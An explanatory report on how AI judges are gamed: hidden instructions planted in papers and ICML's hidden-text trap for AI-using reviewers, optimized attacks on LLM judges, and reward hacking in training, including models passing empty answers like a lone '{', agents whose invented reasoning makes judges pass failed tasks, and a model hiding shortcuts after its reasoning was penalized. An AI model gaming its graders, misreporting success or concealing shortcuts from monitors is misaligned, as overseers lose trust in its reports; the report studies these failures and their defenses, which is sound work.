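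GPT reviewers raised their scores for rewritten papers more than Claude did, which Baumann and colleagues attribute to models' preference for their own writing. That is plausible, but both rewriting models were GPTs. Without a test of papers rewritten by Claude, it remains possible that GPT reviewers might raise their scores more whichever model does the rewriting.

The rewritten papers also resembled one another more than the originals did, much as students' texts converged on previous winners in the classroom ranking competition. Conferences generally allow authors to use AI to improve their writing, so an author can do this openly. ICLR rejects papers whose authors used AI extensively without disclosing it, but disclosing it doesn't remove the higher score.

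### Hidden text that caught reviewers

ICLR now treats hidden instructions to AI reviewers as research misconduct. ICML, another large machine-learning conference, rejects papers that contain them. In 2026, ICML itself used hidden text to catch reviewers who broke their agreement not to use AI.

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains the method. For each paper, the organizers picked two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and added an instruction, invisible to human readers, telling any AI to include both in its review. The chance of picking a particular pair was less than one in ten billion, so an honest reviewer was very unlikely to use both by accident. A person also checked every suspicious review. The organizers estimated the chance of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.01%.

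ICML found 795 violations by 506 reviewers. It requires authors to nominate a reviewer with each paper they submit, and it rejected 497 papers because their nominated reviewers were among the violators. The phrases didn't help anyone's paper, so this was a real trap, unlike the prompts authors used in 2025.

The method evidently missed many people. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports an anonymous survey in which 22.5% of respondents under the ban admitted using AI, though the survey's 1,486 responses may not be representative. The 506 violators caught made up only 3% of the conference's roughly 17,000 reviewers, not all of whom were under the ban. Reviewers could escape detection by rewording the AI's text, and the method was public for most of the review period.

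ICML also randomly assigned some reviewers to the ban and others to a policy that allowed limited use of AI. The two policies led to nearly the same scores and decisions, but many people in both groups broke their rules. The result suggests that a ban without better enforcement changes little, but it doesn't show that AI reviews are harmless.

The trap may also become less effective. In ICML's tests, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time, but developers are training models to ignore such instructions. If a model ignored all of them, dishonest authors couldn't use them to manipulate the review, but the trap also couldn't reveal that the reviewer had used AI.

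### Job applications and student essays

The evidence about applications and essays is weaker. Lin reports that job applicants have put hidden text in their résumés, as in the NCSC's example, but gives no figures for how many got interviews. Teachers have used hidden text against students, for example by hiding an instruction in an assignment to include the words "Frankenstein" and "banana", then looking for those words in the essays.

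The nearest evidence on essay grading comes from experiments with other kinds of text. According to Al Masoud and colleagues, Raina and colleagues found phrases as short as four words that made several older models give nearly any text the top score. Judges that compared two texts were harder to fool than judges that scored each text separately. A school could therefore compare essays in pairs, though this takes more judgments than scoring each essay once and doesn't remove the judges' shared preference for long or polished writing.

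An applicant usually gets one try and no explanation for a rejection, which makes it hard to learn what an employer's system rewards. But if the employer uses a common model, the applicant can test drafts on that model before applying.

### What happened to a commercial judge

Al Masoud and colleagues selected 45 of 863 publications on judges and security for review, and only eight of those describe attacks on judges. One attack, JudgeDeceiver, searches automatically for text that makes a judge choose a particular answer. It succeeded 89–99% of the time on average against open-weight models, compared with about 40% for the best handwritten instructions. Text tuned on a small Llama model also worked 79% of the time against GPT-4. These were older judges, and attacks on weak models have transferred poorly to some newer ones.

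Someone with access to a judge's training data or grading criteria can do more. In one experiment, corrupting 1% of a judge's training data tripled a cheating model's score. In another, small changes to the grading criteria made a judge less accurate on selected topics, but the judge still passed the usual checks. Independent evaluators rated the altered criteria higher than the originals, so careful reading may not be enough to catch such changes.

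Ordinary attacks failed against the defenses of PAI-Judge, a commercial grading service from Alibaba. But when researchers combined automatically optimized text with a long irrelevant ending, the average component score rose from about 1.5 to more than 6. Testing each trick separately had made the service look safer than it was.

### Punishing submitters and limiting practice

Researchers submit under their real names and need good reputations, unlike web spammers, who can discard domains. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* provides for rejecting violators' submissions, recording their names and sharing those names with other conferences on request.

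Suppose a researcher has three papers under review, each with a 25% chance of acceptance, and a hidden prompt would raise one paper's chance to 35%. If the conference rejects only that paper when it finds the prompt, cheating increases the expected number of accepted papers as long as the chance of detection is below 29%. If it rejects all three, that threshold falls to 12%, and sharing offenders' names lowers it further. But penalties need a clear rule and good evidence, so they work much better against hidden text than against a paper rewritten to sound confident.

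Human audits are especially good at catching extreme cheating. Reading 20 randomly chosen answers would expose a program that always gives the same reply. If a company cheated on only 5% of questions, the audit would have a 64% chance of including at least one of those answers, and the cheating could raise the company's win rate by at most five percentage points. Even a small audit therefore limits how much a company can gain by cheating rarely to avoid being caught.

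Using several judges makes it harder to tune a text to one of them. If an attack fools each of seven judges 30% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, it fools a majority only 13% of the time. In one set of tests in the survey, committees of seven different models cut the attacks' success rate to 10–19%. The benefit is smaller when the judges favor similar writing, as Baumann's three AI reviewers may have, since the rewritten papers did better with all of them. A leaderboard that changes its judge has to regrade earlier entries to keep old and new scores comparable.

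Singh and colleagues recommend that Chatbot Arena publish every score and allow perhaps three private versions at a time. Testing three identical copies instead of 27 would reduce the expected gain from luck from about 21 points to 9. A company could still test three new versions every month, so publishing all the scores matters more than the limit. These rules suit Chatbot Arena because companies can't easily replicate its human voters. On AlpacaEval, a company limited to one official entry could still run the same judge privately as often as it liked.

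## 2022 to 2026: Models that learn to exploit the judges that train them

A model can learn to exploit a judge during training without anyone intending it, unlike a company that deliberately tunes its answers to suit a leaderboard's judge. In a common training method, the model writes several answers to each question, and a reward model or LLM judge scores them. The training program then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. Suppose 1% of the answers are an empty phrase that the judge accepts. Each reward makes the phrase a little more common, so the judge rewards it more often in the next round, and within a few hundred rounds it can replace real answers.

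*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as the sum of an answer's true quality, the judge's biases and random noise. This resembles the signal q + m in the model with two sellers. But a seller stops manipulating when further manipulation would cost more than it earns. Training has no similar stopping point, because a model loses nothing by adding an empty phrase, which is easier to produce than a correct solution.

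### When more training makes a model worse

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimization as the stage when the measured reward still rises but the true reward falls. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured when this stage begins. Human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people and trained smaller reward models on its preferences. They then optimized answers for a smaller model's scores and used the large one to measure true quality.

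The simplest way to optimize is best-of-n selection, in which the model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest score. As n grows, the answers it keeps differ more from what the model usually writes. Gao and colleagues measured this difference as d, the square root of a statistical quantity called the KL divergence. For best-of-n, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so d is 2.4 for the best of 1,000 answers and 3.2 for the best of 60,000. The true reward followed the curve

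R = d(α − βd),

where α is the initial rate of improvement and β determines how quickly the reward model's errors cancel it. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, R peaks at 2.5 when d = 5. It returns to zero at d = 10, where the selected answers are no better than the model's ordinary ones.

These values only illustrate the shape. Reaching d = 5 would mean choosing among about 200 billion answers, but the experiments stopped at 60,000. A weaker reward model has a larger β, so its peak comes sooner. With β = 0.25, R peaks at d = 2, which takes about 150 answers. Gao and colleagues chose the curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results well for up to 60,000.

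Answer length shows how the decline can happen. Among ordinary answers, longer ones may be better, so a reward model learns to favor length. Once optimization produces answers much longer than any the reward model learned from, extra length no longer improves them but still raises their score. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem. The size of the model that wrote the answers made little difference, though the study compared only two sizes.

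Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, with ln d in place of the second d in the formula. Developers can't avoid the problem by training directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern there, and correcting for length didn't remove it.

The 2022 experiments may understate the risk with current models. They left out answers that mislead the people who supply the preferences, and Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to actively manipulate a reward model.

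### Empty answers that judges accept as correct

A single flaw in a judge can ruin a training run. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a run in which the judge was Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model. It received the question, the response and the correct answer, and only had to decide whether the response matched the answer. Even so, the model being trained stopped solving problems and instead wrote openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge accepted. Its responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens.

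Zhao and colleagues then tried ten empty responses, including a blank space and a colon, on five sets of problems. The table shows how often judges accepted them. The worst case is the highest acceptance rate for any one response on any one set.

| Judge | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 81% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 67% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 54% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12% | 58% |
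| o1 | 6% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on 160,000 graded answers | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on those and 20,000 cut-off answers | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The last row shows the remedy. Zhao and colleagues had a model write 20,000 solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labeled it wrong and trained the judge on these examples. None of the ten test responses was among them, so the judge had learned something more general than a list of forbidden phrases. It also matched GPT-4o's level of agreement with human graders. Most of the improvement in the average came from ordinary training as a judge, which had already reduced the average to 1.1%. But that still left a worst case of 11.5%, which could be enough for a model trained against the judge to learn the exploit.

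Asking a judge to reason step by step and taking the majority of five verdicts was unreliable. It reduced the large Qwen model's average from 67% to 51% but raised the small one's from 13% to 40%. Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt worked much better for math. On GSM8K, a collection of school math problems, it cut the large model's average from 88% to zero. A judge given the question may solve it and approve the response because its own solution matches the correct answer. On general reasoning questions, where judges often need the question to understand the response, the average fell only from 62% to 50%.

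### Scores that rose while accuracy fell

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues trained two small models on GSM8K with an even cheaper judge, Qwen2.5-1.5B (*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, February 2026). The judge had the correct answers and rated each solution from 1 to 5. In training without safeguards, the judge's scores rose sharply, while accuracy on test questions peaked early and then fell. The model was filling its answers with brackets and made-up HTML tags.

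The table shows the test accuracy of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. A program computed the rule-based reward by comparing the final answer with the correct one and checking its format.

| Training | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| Judge, no safeguard | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| Judge, penalty for moving away from the starting model | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Judge, gradient regularization | 41.0% | 67.8% |
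| Rule-based reward, no safeguard | 52.1% | 72.9% |
| Rule-based reward, gradient regularization | 56.2% | 75.7% |

Gradient regularization penalizes the model when small changes to its parameters would change the reward sharply. A few extra brackets shouldn't turn a bad solution into a good one, so if they raise the score sharply, the judge is probably wrong. The penalty steers training toward answers whose scores change more gradually. In one of the group's experiments, it raised the time for each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, but writing the answers took 7.4 seconds, so the total time barely changed.

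This works only if the judge's errors are narrow. Ackermann and colleagues warn that the method could favor a broad region of wrong scores and even cause reward hacking. A judge's mild preference for long answers might create such a region, since each extra sentence raises the score only a little. They didn't see this happen, but they tested small models, and the results for the larger model appear to come from single runs.

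### Agents that claim success

Judges of AI agents often read the agent's written reasoning as well as its actions and screenshots. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) tested whether false reasoning could mislead these judges, using 800 records of agents carrying out tasks on websites. The researchers rewrote only the reasoning in each record. In one case, an agent had to book a stay from 30 March but clicked on 31 March. When the rewritten reasoning said that the system had confirmed the right date, the judge changed its verdict from failure to success.

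Invented progress was the most effective change, and raised the share of failed attempts that GPT-4o passed by 20 to 30 percentage points. The study's headline figure, an increase of up to 90%, is relative to the original error rate. A warning not to trust the agent's reasoning reduced the effect on GPT-4o from 27 points to 18, and on the stronger o4-mini from 7.5 to 3. But judges that were better at resisting manipulation often rejected more of the attempts that had succeeded.

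The researchers didn't train any agents on these verdicts, so *Gaming the Judge* shows only that training could reward such reasoning. Agents can easily produce it, though. The researchers told one agent to report any problems and another to sound confident and play problems down. The two agents succeeded about equally often, but two judges overstated the confident agent's success rate by 20 and 23 points.

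A judge could ignore the reasoning or check each claim against the screenshots. Penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning is riskier. Dragan and Popa (2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that after Google accidentally did this in a training run, the model's openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

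### Predicting which loophole training will find

A judge can have many flaws, and testing the judge alone doesn't show which one a model will exploit. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, started from the fact that training can reinforce a flaw only if the model produces the pattern and the judge accepts it. Their audit therefore measures both before training begins. They collected 4,000 answers from the model to find how often it produced each of 14 known patterns, and they gave each pattern to the judge on 471 problems. Each round of training used 256 answers, so the number of rewards to expect per round, which they call exposure, is

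exposure = 256 × (share of answers with the pattern) × (share of those the judge accepts).

They predicted that training would first exploit the pattern with the highest exposure.

Their 1.5-billion-parameter model hardly ever produced these patterns naturally (19 cases in 174,760 answers), so they planted the patterns at different rates in the data for an earlier stage of training. They then trained the model for 300 rounds on math problems, with one of seven judges as the only source of reward.

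The model learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 it started with the pattern that had the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone would have identified that pattern in 6 of the 12 runs, and the model's habits alone would have identified it in only 2.

Lyu and colleagues recorded their predictions before ten further runs. In six of these runs, they planted one pattern that the model produced more often and another that the judge accepted more often. The table shows one run for each of the three pairs they used.

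| Pattern | Share of answers | Judge accepts | Exposure | Exploited first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim to have used an advanced method | 2.1% | 61% | 3.3 | Yes |
| Claim that a proof exists | 0.6% | 90% | 1.4 | No |
| A lone "{" | 2.5% | 69% | 4.3 | Yes |
| "Thought process:" | 0.7% | 86% | 1.5 | No |
| Claim that a proof exists | 1.4% | 90% | 3.2 | Yes |
| Fake system message | 1.9% | 30% | 1.4 | No |

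Exposure identified the right pattern in all six runs, and exploitation began within the range of rounds the researchers had predicted. In the other four runs, the researchers blocked one pattern with a rule. Exposure identified the right pattern in three of these runs, and the acceptance rate did so in none. Blocking the previously exploited pattern delayed exploitation by only 10 or 20 rounds, after which the model exploited another one. Similarly, when search engines filtered out one kind of keyword stuffing, spammers switched to another.

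A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers poorly predicted whether the model would exploit it. On hard problems, the model exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, but exploited that judge's base model, which was only 93.3% accurate, in one run of three. Newer judges can have the same flaws. Qwen3.6, released in 2026, accepted a lone "{" as the correct answer to 85% of the problems.

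All the exploitation occurred on hard problems. Training compares each answer with seven others to the same question, and it reinforces an accepted answer more strongly when the judge accepts few of them. By the method's formula, an accepted answer gets an advantage of about 1.9 if the judge accepts a fifth of the answers and about 0.7 if it accepts two thirds. A developer could reduce the risk by choosing easier problems, but the model would probably learn less.

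The audit predicts only the first exploit. In four runs, the judge accepted the pattern that lost at first more often than the one that won, and in three of those runs the losing pattern had taken over by the end. Once most answers use the first exploit, only a pattern that the judge accepts even more often can score above average.

All this evidence comes from one small model with planted habits. Without those habits, the model exploited nothing in 300 rounds. A larger model might find a pattern that isn't on the list, and the audit can't estimate the exposure of a pattern nobody has thought to test.

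### What a developer controls and a search engine doesn't

A model in training has no income to cut off, as spammers did, and it tries new answers much faster than they could try new pages. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, a typical run sent 76,800 answers to the judge in about five hours on a single graphics processor.

In other ways, the developer has a much easier task than Google. Google can't choose what spammers write or make them forget a trick that worked. The developer chooses the training data and can stop training at any time, go back to a copy of the model saved before it learned the exploit, and continue with a different judge.

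Rejecting good content also does less harm in training than in search, where it hurts honest businesses. When a judge rejects a good answer, training loses only one useful example. A developer can therefore use a stricter judge than a search engine could, as long as the judge doesn't keep rejecting the same kind of good answer.

### Checkable rewards and panels of judges

Developers can avoid most of these problems when a program can check the answer. In Ackermann and colleagues' experiment, rule-based rewards without any safeguard produced better results than the judge with the best safeguard. But many tasks have no answer that a program can check, and the check may have gaps.

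*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes cases in which systems that automatically improved AI prompts produced misleading scores. In one case, a model had to rewrite a judge's instructions so that the judge's ratings of software came closer to reference ratings, most of them from another model. The model replaced the whole scoring guide with placeholder text, so the judge returned no ratings and the testing program filled in a 3 out of 5 for every one. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the system kept the useless instructions. In another case, agents passed every test by reading stored answers, though their true success rate was 68%.

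Wahi recommends letting mechanical checks overrule a judge's approval, but never the reverse. The invented 3s came from a mechanical rule, though, so developers have to test the checks too. One proposed test is a task that no honest agent can pass, so a perfect score is evidence of cheating.

For questions without a checkable answer, developers often give the judge a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should cover. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models that was not used in training checked the results. Every 25 rounds, the researchers looked at the points the judge had just begun to credit. On medical questions, the share of these points that all three panel models rejected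 rose from 39% to 65% with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one.

A better judge doesn't help if the rubric leaves something out. Even when the model was trained with the strong judge, judges using the rubric preferred its answers, while judges without the rubric preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers covered more of the rubric's points but were less accurate and less concise.

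Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. The weak and strong judges in the rubric experiment made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions, such as giving full credit when an answer met only half of a two-part requirement. In Lyu and colleagues' audit, Qwen3.6 accepted the lone "{" on 85% of problems and Qwen2.5-7B on 69%, so a panel that required both to agree would still accept it on at least 54%. Another judge, xVerify, accepted each of the 14 patterns on at most 0.4% of problems. Requiring its approval would stop nearly all of these exploits, but in a majority vote the other two could outvote it.

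### Changing the judge and stopping in time

Developers can also replace a reward model before training has gone too far, by collecting preferences on the trained model's latest answers and using them to build a new one. On the curve with α = 1 and β = 0.1, optimizing against one reward model to d = 10 gains nothing. Switching to a new one at d = 5 would gain 2.5 from each, for a total of 5. This assumes that the new reward model is as good as the first and that the two distances add up. Gao and colleagues made the same assumptions when they calculated the benefit for reinforcement learning, but they didn't test them.

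Another method, which takes fewer resources, is to vary what the judge rewards. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random part of each rubric at every training step, so the model can't rely on the same weakness every time. With 30–50% of each rubric removed, a stronger judge's scores on new questions improved by up to 3% on one benchmark and 7% on another. This supports the prediction that a changing target is harder to exploit, but the gains are modest, and the judge itself stayed the same.

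Early stopping can avoid the decline, and the timing doesn't have to be exact. On the same curve, stopping at d = 4 or d = 6 gives 2.4, almost as much as the peak of 2.5. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty for moving away from the starting model had much the same effect as early stopping. But the developer can't tell when to stop from the training judge's scores. In the rubric experiment, the weak judge's scores kept rising until about the end of training, while the panel's peaked midway.

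Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that requires no second judge. They show the model the rubric, have it write answers, and calculate how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. The gap between the likelihoods with and without the rubric shrinks as the model learns the rubric's criteria. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 rounds of the panel's highest score. Ackermann and colleagues saw the reward become steeper when hacking began, which may also be a warning sign.

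But stopping training early can't make up for a weak judge. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 after 200 rounds and had lost a quarter of its gain by round 450. The model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end, when it scored 0.316.
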